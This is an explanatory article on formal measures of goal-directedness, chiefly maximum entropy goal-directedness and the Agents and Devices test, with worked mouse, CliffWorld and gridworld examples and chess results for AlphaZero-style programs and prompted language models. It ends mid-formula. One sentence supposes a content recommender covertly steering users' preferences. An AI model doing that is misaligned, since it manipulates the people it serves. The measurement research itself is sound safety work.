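# Formal measures of goal-directedness applied to game-playing agents and language models

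## The two kinds of system and what a measure needs from them

Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour. A chess program that keeps finding winning moves seems to have a lot of it, while one that moves at random seems to have none. Several research groups have proposed formulas to replace such impressions with a number. One motive is safety. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that many worries about harmful AI concern systems that pursue goals.

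The formulas raise the question of whether one number can measure goal-directedness in both a chess program and a language model asked to play chess, and whether it would mean the same thing for each. Both systems take in a position and output a move, but they choose the move in very different ways, and a measure can use any of the steps in between.

### How AlphaZero picks a move

A search-based game agent is a program that chooses moves by exploring future positions, usually with guidance from a trained network. The standard example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure.

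The neural network takes the board as a stack of 8×8 grids. Some grids mark where each type of piece stands, now and in the seven positions before. Others hold castling rights, the move count and the number of times the position has occurred. The network returns a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest. The network also returns a single value that estimates the result of the game, on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) likens the move probabilities to a "first glance" at the board.

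AlphaZero supplements its network's initial assessment of a position with a Monte Carlo tree search, a long series of simulated continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path of moves, favouring those that earlier simulations have seldom tried, that the network rates as likely, and that have led to good positions so far. When the path reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it. The program then carries that value back along the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating its average value. Moves that keep leading to good positions collect more visits. In training, each search ran 800 simulations and took about 40 milliseconds.

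In matches, AlphaZero plays the most-visited move. In training, it draws a move at random in proportion to the visit counts, which gives it a wider range of games to learn from. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes a version that does this only for the first 30 moves of each game. The same program's play can therefore be varied or close to deterministic, depending on one setting.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) includes snapshots of one search from a game against the engine Stockfish, taken after 100 simulations and then at each tenfold increase up to a million. The search explored pushing a pawn to c6, but the program eventually played a pawn to d5. The move alone does not show that the search explored the alternative.

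The network starts with random parameters and learns from games that AlphaZero plays against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its value estimate gets closer to the actual result and its move probabilities get closer to the visit counts. The result of the game is the only outcome that is scored, so winning is the obvious candidate for AlphaZero's goal.

### How a prompted language model picks a move

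A prompted language model receives its task as text and acts by writing, with or without added tools and memory. To get a chess move from one, a researcher writes an instruction, adds the position in some notation and sends both to the model. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a fragment of one), the software draws one token, and the cycle repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens. Many models write out their reasoning before answering. A separate program, the parser, then searches the answer for a move.

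In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) ran this procedure on 1,500 positions. They gave each position in FEN, a one-line text code for a chess board, and used the same prompt throughout to ask for the strongest move and a short justification in a fixed format. They counted an answer as illegal if it broke the rules of chess or if the parser could not extract a move from it. They also gave the same positions to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source AlphaZero-style program.

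A third of the positions were well-known openings, and another third were boards with pieces scattered at random. Claude Opus 4.6 gave illegal answers in 2.2% of the openings and 72.0% of the scattered boards, and Gemini 3 Flash in 0.2% and 51.6%. Leela gave none, because programs of its type discard illegal moves before choosing. A language model has no such filter and can write any string, though only a few strings are legal moves. Claude and Gemini both ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and stronger models have appeared since. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate reduced the average value its moves lost by 72%, and took about 3,400 tokens per opening position and 17,000 per scattered board.

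A model's score also depends on the set-up around it. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), models acted through three commands, which showed the board, listed the legal moves and made a move. The temperature was 0.3, the models had no record of earlier moves, and a model lost the game if it used up its ten exchanges per move or three attempts per exchange. Against an opponent that moved at random, o4-mini at low reasoning effort scored 73.3%, on a scale where 50% means as many wins as losses. It scored 96.7% when the prompt supplied the board and the legal moves, leaving only the command to move. When the list of legal moves was withheld, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, but o4-mini's rose to 86.7%. Each figure comes from 30 games, so small gaps would mean little, but these gaps are not small.

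The prompt formats in *ChessArena* (2025) differ even more. One supplies the position and forbids reasoning, while another supplies only the moves played so far and leaves the model to reconstruct the board. In all of these studies, a score measures the model together with its prompt, parser and retry rules.

Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, contrasts engines such as Stockfish, which evaluate millions of positions per second, with language models, which rely on pattern recognition to narrow the options. AlphaZero doesn't fit neatly on either side, because it searched about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million and depended on its network to pick out the ones worth searching. A firmer difference is that AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure whose steps anyone can count, whereas a language model, if it looks ahead at all, does so inside its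 network or in the text it writes.

### Policies, utilities and two kinds of entropy

Most measures describe a system in the same few terms. MacDermott and colleagues introduce theirs with the example of a mouse that stands in the middle of a small grid, sees cheese to its left or right, and moves one way or the other.

A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Move towards the cheese with probability 0.8" is a policy for the mouse.

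A **utility function** represents a candidate goal by giving each outcome a numerical score. For the mouse, the score might be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For a chess player, it might be +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

A **Markov decision process** extends this to a sequence of decisions. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Chess against an opponent with a fixed policy is a Markov decision process in which positions are states, legal moves are actions, and the opponent's policy determines the probability of each next state. The state must include some history, because a position that occurs three times can end the game in a draw. AlphaZero's input,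 for example, includes a repetition count.

**Entropy** measures how spread out a policy's choices are. For a policy π in one situation it is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where the sum runs over the actions a. With natural logarithms, a mouse that picks a side by coin flip has entropy log 2, or 0.69. The mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time has 0.50, and one that always does so has 0. A player who chose evenly among White's 20 legal first moves in chess would have log 20, about 3.0.

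**Cross-entropy** measures how badly a forecast q predicts a policy π:

H(π, q) = −Σ π(a) log q(a).

For the mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time, a forecaster who expects a coin flip scores 0.69, and one who expects exactly 80% scores 0.50, the best possible score. A forecaster who expects 99% scores 0.93, so an overconfident forecast about the goal can score worse than one that assumes no goal. Cross-entropy is infinite when a forecast gives zero probability to something that then happens, as when a forecast covers only legal moves and the system makes an illegal one. AlphaZero's training minimises a cross-entropy between the visit counts and the network's move probabilities. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, is also based on cross-entropy.

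### The intentional stance

Most of the measures start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that describing a system as having goals can be justified if doing so predicts its behaviour well. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asks how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. The player could use the laws of nature to work out how the machine's physical state will change, which Dennett calls the physical stance. Or the player could follow the program's instructions and assume that the machine works as designed, which he calls the design stance. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their programmers to predict in either way. The remaining option was to work out the best move, given the goals of chess, the rules and the information the machine had, and expect the machine to make it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance.

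Dennett claims only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer helps to explain and predict what it does, not that the computer really has them. Adopting the intentional stance is a practical decision, and the same person can take it when playing against the computer and take the physical stance when repairing it.

He also acknowledges that such predictions can fail. The observer may be wrong about the machine's goals or information, the position may have no single best move, or the observer may play worse than the machine. Nearly everyone plays worse than AlphaZero, but researchers can get around this by using a strong engine to evaluate the moves, as Pleiss and colleagues did with Stockfish.

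Dennett also notes that when a prediction about a person fails, people first revise their view of what that person knew or wanted, and only later doubt the person's rationality. This is sensible in daily life, but an observer who may revise the goal after every surprise can make almost any behaviour look purposeful. A formal measure therefore has to limit how freely the goal can be revised.

On scattered boards, language models usually make illegal moves, which an observer who assumed they were trying to win would not expect. A model may have the goal of winning but lose track of the pieces, or it may be reproducing patterns from familiar games without that goal. Pleiss and colleagues think that the models rely on familiar patterns, though they grant that scattered boards also differ from openings in material and tactics. They measured the legality and quality of moves, and neither measurement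 is enough to distinguish a player that is trying to win and failing from one that is not trying.

### What every measure requires

To build a numerical measure from the intentional stance, a researcher needs a record or model of the behaviour, a candidate goal, and either a rival explanation or a test by intervention.

MacDermott and colleagues accept either a full policy or a set of recorded runs as the behaviour to be measured, since averaging over the runs gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's score. A single AlphaZero search gives a distribution over moves through its visit counts. To get one from a language model, the researcher usually has to send the same prompt many times and decide how to treat answers that contain no legal move. The researcher must also choose which of these probabilities to count as the system's policy, and that choice can change the score.

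The candidate goal is easy to name for AlphaZero but harder to name for a language model. A chess prompt calls for both a strong move and a particular format, and a model can fail at either. In Kolasani and colleagues' games against the random opponent, models without special training in reasoning lost 71.9% of their games by failing to give a valid command and only 2.8% by checkmate. A utility function based only on wins and losses gives both kinds of loss the same score.

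Random choice is the simplest rival explanation. It suits AlphaZero, which always plays legal moves, better than it suits a language model. In tests by Pleiss and colleagues, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort all did worse on average than random legal play, except for GPT-5 in well-known openings. They scored lower partly because every illegal answer counted as a lost game. Recall of familiar games would be a more informative rival explanation, but it is harder to express as a set of probabilities.

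Intervention can test for goal-directedness without a rival explanation to compare against. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as a device built for the purpose would, so a record of its behavior can't distinguish the two. They ask whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A similar experiment in chess would change a rule and check whether the play changes too. The player needs some way of learning about the change. For AlphaZero, this means using the new rules in its search, and for a language model, it means adding a sentence to the prompt.

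## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better an observer can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by making the simplest alternative assumption, that it picks actions at random. MacDermott and colleagues presented MEG at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

To compute such a gain, an observer has to turn the goal into probabilities. Dennett's chess player expects the machine to make the best move, and so gives every other move a probability of zero. A single mistake by the machine would then make the cross-entropy infinite. The same would happen with a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, although the cheese explains much of what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore derive a family of forecasts from each goal, one for every level of competence, and keep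 the one that fits best.

### From a goal to a forecast

Maximum entropy goal-directedness is defined on a causal influence diagram, a causal graph that marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities. For example, in a diagram of a mouse and some cheese, the cheese's position influences which way the mouse moves, and the position and the move together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The utility depends on that outcome. This utility is the observer's hypothesis and doesn't have to match anything in the mouse's head.

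The calculation starts with the range of average utilities that policies can achieve. For the mouse, this runs from −1, if it always misses the cheese, to +1, if it always gets it. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

For each of these averages, the observer then finds the most random (highest-entropy) policy that achieves it. Several policies average 0.6. For example, a mouse could head for the cheese 80% of the time wherever it is, or 100% of the time when it is on the left and 60% when it is on the right. The first policy is more random, so the observer uses it as the forecast. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957 and under which a forecast should satisfy its constraint and assume as little as possible beyond it. By choosing the second policy, the observer would also be assuming that the mouse is better at finding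 cheese on the left, which doesn't follow from its liking for cheese.

When there is only one decision to make, the most random policies all have the form

π_β(a) = exp(β · E[U | a]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | a′]),

where E[U | a] is the expected utility of action a and the sum runs over all the available actions. The rationality parameter β sets how sharply the modelled agent favours actions with higher utility. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. For the mouse, the formula gives a success rate of 1/(1 + e^(−2β)), which equals 80% when β = log 2, or about 0.69.

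Finally, the observer picks the member of this family that best predicts what the system really does, and subtracts the score of random guessing:

MEG(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π′(a | s) − log(1/|A|) ) ].

Here π′ ranges over the family of forecasts, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and |A| is the number of actions available at each. E_π is an average over the situations and actions that come up when the system follows its own policy π.

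For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best forecast has β = log 2. It scores −0.50 and a coin flip scores −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. An infinite β perfectly predicts a mouse that always goes to the cheese, so that mouse's MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how much evidence there is for a goal-directed policy over a random one. In the mouse example, a score of 0.19 means that the goal-based forecast typically gives the mouse's move about 1.2 times the probability that a coin flip would. Over ten separate trials, this compounds to odds of about 7 to 1 favoring the goal-directed policy. For the perfect mouse, the odds are 1,024 to 1.

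When the score is estimated from recorded runs instead of the full policy, the estimate is unbiased for any forecast chosen in advance, but biased upward if the same few runs are also used to choose β. For example, a mouse that decides by coin flip has a true score of 0. In a single trial, it either reaches the cheese or misses it. Setting β to plus or minus infinity predicts that outcome perfectly, so the estimate is 0.69. The excess falls to roughly 0.005 after a hundred trials.

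### What the score can and cannot be

MEG is never negative, because every family of forecasts includes random choice (at β = 0). Its upper limit is the sum of log |A| over all decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal policy for the utility function. If several actions are equally good for the goal, choosing one of them is weaker evidence of pursuing it and scores lower. If the utility function gives every outcome the same value, every policy is optimal and scores 0.

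The upper limit grows with the size of the problem. A mouse with one choice between two directions can score at most 0.69, while an agent that chooses among four directions 40 times in a row can score up to 40 × log 4, about 55. A raw MEG score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions the system made and how many options it had. Dividing by the upper limit would put scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where the 80% mouse would get 0.28. MacDermott and colleagues do not rescale their scores this way, and a shared scale would not by itself make different problems equally demanding.

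A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot influence. If the mouse's utility depended only on tomorrow's weather, every policy would have the same expected utility, and the most random policy with that utility would be the coin flip. The mouse would therefore score 0 for that goal, however regular its behavior was.

Utility functions have no natural units. A player who values a win at 10 and a loss at −10 has the same preferences as one who values them at 1 and −1, so a measure should give the same result for both utility functions. MEG does, because multiplying all the utilities by a constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the most random policy for a given level of utility.

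Because the constant β may be negative, the score stays the same when the mouse's utility is multiplied by −1, which turns a liking for cheese into an aversion. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time gets β = −log 2 and a MEG of 0.19. Oddly, this also means that a program that always loses at a game scores as high as one that always wins.

MacDermott and colleagues defend giving a positive score to a policy that always loses on the ground that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. Losing every time is as unlikely to happen by luck as winning every time. For readers who prefer a negative score, they suggest changing the sign whenever the policy does worse than random choice, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. Anyone using the unsigned version should also report the average utility, because otherwise a system that does worse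 than random because of a systematic defect would look like one with a purpose.

### The link to inverse reinforcement learning

MEG adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Researchers in that field usually assume the agent has a goal and look for the one that fits, whereas MEG measures how well a goal fits at all.

The method is maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed around 2010. A researcher chooses some features of the situation, such as the agent's distance from a target. The algorithm looks for a policy that matches the observed agent's average on every feature and is otherwise as random as possible. The solution gives each feature a weight, and the weighted sum of the features serves as the inferred utility function. The method is called "causal"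 because it measures the entropy of each decision given only what the agent could observe when making it.

This method can only return utility functions that are linear in the chosen features, and it has no formal way to test a utility function the researcher already has in mind. People do plug other utility functions into the formula, but the result then depends on the units. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, MacDermott and colleagues find that the forecast scores −0.13 with the original utilities U and −0.018 with 2U, so the mouse would seem more strongly directed at 2U than at U. For the 80% mouse, doubling the utilities lowers the score from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a coin flip, because it makes the forecast overconfident about a mouse that often fails.

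MEG fits β separately for each utility function, so the scale of the utilities doesn't affect its forecast. If the utilities double, the best β halves and the forecast stays the same.

### Computing MEG for a known utility function

With a single decision, the forecast can be written down directly. In a Markov decision process, an early action also affects which choices come up later, so the algorithm works backwards from the last decision. This procedure is called soft value iteration. At the last step, the value of an action is its expected utility. At each earlier step t, the value of action a in state s is

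Q_t(s, a) = E[ U_t + (1/β) log Σ exp(β · Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)) ],

where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. The forecast then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β · Q_t(s, a)).

The logarithm in the formula is a softened maximum. Suppose the next state offers two actions, worth 1 and 0. An agent that always chose the better one would value the state at 1. The softened maximum is almost exactly 1 when β is 10, but 1.31 when β is 1. The extra 0.31 is a bonus for having a choice, included because the forecast should be as random as possible over the whole sequence of decisions, and a state with several tolerable continuations allows more randomness.

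The remaining task is to find the best β. MacDermott and colleagues show that the slope of the predictive accuracy with respect to β is

E_π[U] − E_{π_β}[U],

the average utility of the observed policy minus that of the forecast. If the observed system does better than the forecast, β should go up, and if it does worse, β should go down. The accuracy has a single peak, so repeated small steps lead to it.

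For the 80% mouse, the search might start at β = 0. The forecast then averages 0 and the mouse averages 0.6, so a full step raises β to 0.6. There the forecast averages 0.54, so the next step raises β to 0.66. The step after that raises it to 0.68, and β converges to log 2. For a perfect mouse, β would rise without limit, but the score would still converge to 0.69.

The slope formula implies that two policies with the same average utility have the same MEG, though MacDermott and colleagues do not state this explicitly. The observed policy enters the formula only through its average utility, and every policy has an accuracy of 0 at β = 0, so the two policies have the same accuracy at every β.

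The mouse that always finds the cheese on the left and finds it 60% of the time on the right has an average utility of 0.6, so its MEG is 0.19, the same as that of the mouse with equal success rates on both sides. A mouse that always turns left is completely predictable, but its MEG with respect to cheese is 0 because it finds the cheese half the time, as it would by turning at random.

Within one environment and for one utility function, known-utility MEG ranks all policies that beat random choice by their average utility. It converts performance into a scale of evidence but adds no information about how the system achieved that performance, so a capable agent that is hardly trying can get the same score as a weak agent that is trying hard.

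### When the utility function is unknown

The observer often suspects that a system has some goal but does not know which one. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. For such cases, they define MEG as the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves.

The class can be every utility function over some set of variables. If the observer knows only that the mouse might care about the cheese, scale invariance reduces the possibilities to three: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers missing it or is indifferent. Because winning and losing are symmetric, either preference gives the 80% mouse a score of 0.19, so the unknown-utility score is also 0.19. The observer must exclude the system's own actions from the variables, because otherwise every deterministic policy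 would perfectly fit some utility function.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about intermediate goals. In their example, a mouse moves twice along a corridor and smells at each step which way the cheese is. Its moves can affect its final reward only through the state in which it ends up, so the theorem implies that its goal-directedness score must be at least as high for that state as for the reward. An observer can therefore look for evidence of a distant goal in nearer variables, provided that these account for the whole connection between the decisions and the goal.

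For larger classes, the second algorithm represents the utility function as a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters together with β. Each step raises the utility of states that the observed system visits more often than forecast and lowers the utility of those it visits less often. The algorithm must then rerun soft value iteration with the new utilities.

Unlike the search for β alone, this search can get stuck on a local peak, where small changes to the network no longer improve the fit but a very different utility function would. The result is therefore a lower bound. A low score may mean that no goal in the class explains the behaviour, or only that the search missed one that does.

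### Results in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms on CliffWorld, a grid 4 squares high and 10 wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between these corners, and with probability 0.3 a wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended. Each step earns +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-utility scores, a network with one hidden layer of 256 units assigned a utility to each state.

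MacDermott and colleagues used optimal policies, and versions of them with added random actions, rather than policies from trained agents. They chose these so they knew in advance roughly how the scores should behave.

One experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, along the top row and the last column. For each version they scored an optimal policy:

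| Goal squares | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that known-utility MEG falls as the task gets easier. They reason that when more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of a purpose. The largest drop fits this explanation, but the score rises again from 16.8 to 18.9 when the goal grows from three squares to four, which they do not comment on.

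Under this definition, enlarging the goal can raise an optimal policy's score. The score equals the upper limit minus the entropy of the most random optimal policy, so it is lower when the agent has more freedom in how it earns the full reward. A larger goal usually leaves more freedom. But a new goal square that the agent can reach sooner may make previously optimal routes too long, which reduces that freedom. It is unclear whether this happened in CliffWorld, since the paper does not list the competing routes.

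The unknown-utility score hardly changes. MacDermott and colleagues explain that even when the goal has four squares, the optimal policy keeps heading for the nearest ones. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the environment's own reward does, and is as hard to satisfy as the original task. Maps of where the agent spends its time support this explanation.

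The row for one goal square also shows why the measured score is a lower bound. Training a network that could represent the environment's reward should produce a utility function that scores at least 37.8. In a world of 40 squares, the average over several runs was 34.3, about a tenth lower.

The other experiment made the agent less competent. With probability ε the agent took a random action, and otherwise it took the optimal one:

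| ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the policy becomes more random, as they should. The small rise in the known-utility score at ε = 0.9 could mean that the policy's average reward had fallen just below that of random choice, which would also raise an unsigned measure. Numbers this small could also come from a calculation that had not fully converged.

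The gap between the columns is harder to explain. At ε = 0.1, unknown-utility MEG is eleven times known-utility MEG. A narrower goal cannot be the reason here, because the environment's reward already has a single goal square. For the optimal policy with that reward, the two scores were close, at 34.3 and 37.8. If the two experiments are comparable, making a tenth of the actions random reduced the unknown-utility score by 24% and the known-utility score by 94%.

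Part of that drop may be real. Random steps next to a cliff greatly reduce the average reward, and known-utility MEG depends only on that average and is most sensitive to it near the optimum. A learned utility function could give the cliff less weight and so predict the same agent better. But for ε from 0.1 to 0.4, the known-utility scores are a nearly constant 8% to 9% of the unknown-utility scores, which a difference in scale between the columns would also produce. The paper does not mention the gap or give the average rewards that would help to explain it, so the cause is unknown. The figure of 2.4 is therefore weak evidence for any claim about how quickly mistakes reduce goal-directedness.

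Readers also cannot convert the CliffWorld scores into fractions of the maximum using the paper alone, because the episode length is given only in the accompanying code.

A high unknown-utility score also does not identify the goal. MacDermott and colleagues adapted their algorithm from the open-source software library imitation. A tutorial for the library, *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the point on a CliffWorld 7 squares wide. The expert policy earned an average reward of 325 per 40-step episode. A policy derived from a utility function linear in the agent's coordinates earned only 116, while one derived from a network with 256 hidden units earned 325.

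The network's utilities were nevertheless quite different from the true rewards. It assigned squares below the top row almost as much utility as the top-row squares above them, because the wind would eventually carry the agent up. Both utility functions lead to practically the same behaviour, so observing the agent in that environment could not show which one it had.

### Access to the environment and the cost of computing

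A record of what a system did is not enough to compute MEG, because predicting what an agent with a certain goal would do requires knowing where the actions the system did not take would have led. MacDermott and colleagues' method therefore requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment, but not an explicit causal model of it. This is easy in games, where a program can replay any position as often as necessary, but an agent's dealings with real customers cannot be replayed. In a two-player game, the observer also needs the opponent's policy, because the opponent is part of the environment.

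Computation is a further obstacle because every adjustment of β requires a new pass of soft value iteration through all states, actions and time steps. In a grid of 40 squares, with four directions and 40 steps, one pass would fill in 6,400 values, and MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a personal laptop. Chess has far too many positions to go through one by one. If the utility function is also unknown, each change to the network that represents it requires another full pass.

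MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation may be intractable in large problems. They suggest estimating the values from samples, which would make the lower bound approximate. Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points to two successors of the original method, Guided Cost Learning and Adversarial IRL, that work on continuous control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. These results are somewhat encouraging, but they concern learning rewards, and a reward good enough to imitate an agent may still give a poor estimate of its MEG.

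The published MEG scores cover only one example mouse and one small grid, and no one appears to have published an extension of MEG or applied it to larger systems in 2025 or 2026. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) both cite the MEG paper but measure goal-directedness in other ways. MacDermott and colleagues had hoped to apply MEG inside neural networks, using utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input.

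## Tests of whether a goal explains behaviour better than a rival account

Maximum entropy goal-directedness compares a goal with random choice, which is easy to beat. If the cheese is always on the left and the mouse always turns left, the mouse gets the top score of 0.69, even though "it always turns left" predicts its moves exactly as well as "it wants the cheese". A stricter test would compare the goal with other explanations that also predict regular behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed such a test, and MacDermott and colleagues describe it as the work closest to their own.

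### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if the observer describes it by a rule linking inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by what it tries to maximise. Any physical system can be described either way, so the test is which description better predicts its behaviour.

Three examples that Dennett used show when a goal explains behaviour more simply than a mechanical account does. An observer could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, and a modern case is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without tree search. A mechanical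 description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. By this standard a system does not have to search to count as an agent, so a language model that picked its moves without looking ahead could also qualify.

To turn this into a calculation, the observer records a system's inputs x and outputs y and works out how probable each kind of description makes the outputs. Nobody knows in advance which device or which agent the system might be, so the observer averages over many of each:

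M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)

The first sum runs over devices d. The second runs over utility functions u, where π_u is the policy of an agent that pursues u. The weights w in each sum add up to 1 and express how plausible the observer found each candidate beforehand. If the observer starts with even odds between agents and devices, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

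Each agent in the mixture takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The calculation averages the likelihood over all error rates ε from 0 to 1. This avoids the upward bias that MEG has when the observer has only a few runs, because error rates that fit badly lower the average.

### Six paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They chose its paths by hand. The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon. The device mixture contains systems that react only to the cell in front of them and to their own last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves make 24 combinations, so there are more than 10^14 deterministic rules for choosing the next move.

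Suppose the triangle moves ten steps straight up, through empty cells, towards a red balloon. The agent mixture gives this path a probability of at least 1/44, which is 1/4 for the red balloon times 1/11 from averaging over the error rates. The device mixture gives it 1/286, because it also covers many other ways of reacting to an empty cell. The probability of "agent" is therefore at least 87%. If all the balloons were below the triangle, the same ten steps would take it away from every goal, and the probability of "agent" would fall below 3%.

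The published results give the negative logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to a path, so the lower number marks the better explanation:

| Path | Device | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
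| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

All but the last verdict are close to certain. For the path with two targets, Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent mixture that allows the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Without that allowance, the agent score is 92.1 and the path looks like the work of a device. The allowance is reasonable because people often change goals, but it also shows that the verdict depends on what the observer counts as an agent.

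The random path gets a 92% probability of "device", although neither description fits it. A forecaster who gave each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6 (100 × log 4), which is better than both mixtures. The formula only divides the probability between two candidates, so a bad explanation can get a high probability when the other is slightly worse.

On the 66-step path to the blue balloon, uniform guessing would score 91.5. The agent mixture improves on that by 19.5, and the device mixture improves on it by 8.0 without treating balloons as goals. A measure that compared the agent mixture only with random choice would attribute the full 19.5 to the goal.

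The probability of "agent" also does not measure how strongly a system pursues its goal. The odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1 for the direct route to the magenta balloon and almost 100,000 to 1 for the roundabout route to the blue one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the detours. Evidence also accumulates with every step, so a score near 1 can mean that the observer watched for a long time. For the triangle moving straight up, the probability of "agent" is 87% after ten steps and 95% after 20, though the behaviour has not changed.

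### Which devices and which goals

The wall-follower shows how much the result depends on which candidate explanations are included. Orseau and colleagues note that the rule "turn right at a wall" explains its path without any purpose, though an observer might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, however, so the agent mixture did not include that explanation. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) points out that work of this kind assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents from the start. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no measure based on the intentional stance can be objective.

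If the device mixture included every computable device, each weighted by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its description in bits, the evidence for "agent" could never exceed a fixed amount, however long the observer watched. A program that works out the best action for a goal and then takes it is itself a computable device, so the mixture would contain a copy of every agent. Describing the planning procedure would add only a fixed number of bits to each copy's description, and that number would be the limit on the evidence.

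Penalising devices for slow computation as well as for length reduces the problem, since planning is slow. But agent descriptions are not penalised for their planning, so almost anything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the length penalty on goals, though the theory gives no reason to choose a factor of two.

In chess, the framework could at least include imitation as a rival explanation, which a comparison with random choice leaves out. The device mixture can include any model that assigns probabilities to outputs, such as a neural network trained to imitate human games. A language model that plays by recalling familiar games should then look like a device, while one that finds strong moves in unfamiliar positions should look more like an agent. Orseau and colleagues did not test anything on this scale. A good enough imitator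 of strong players would also reproduce much of what makes their play look purposeful.

### Kosoy's complexity score

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes a score that relies on the same intuition as the AlphaGo example, in which a short goal accounts for a complicated policy. The score of a policy π is

g(π) = max [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

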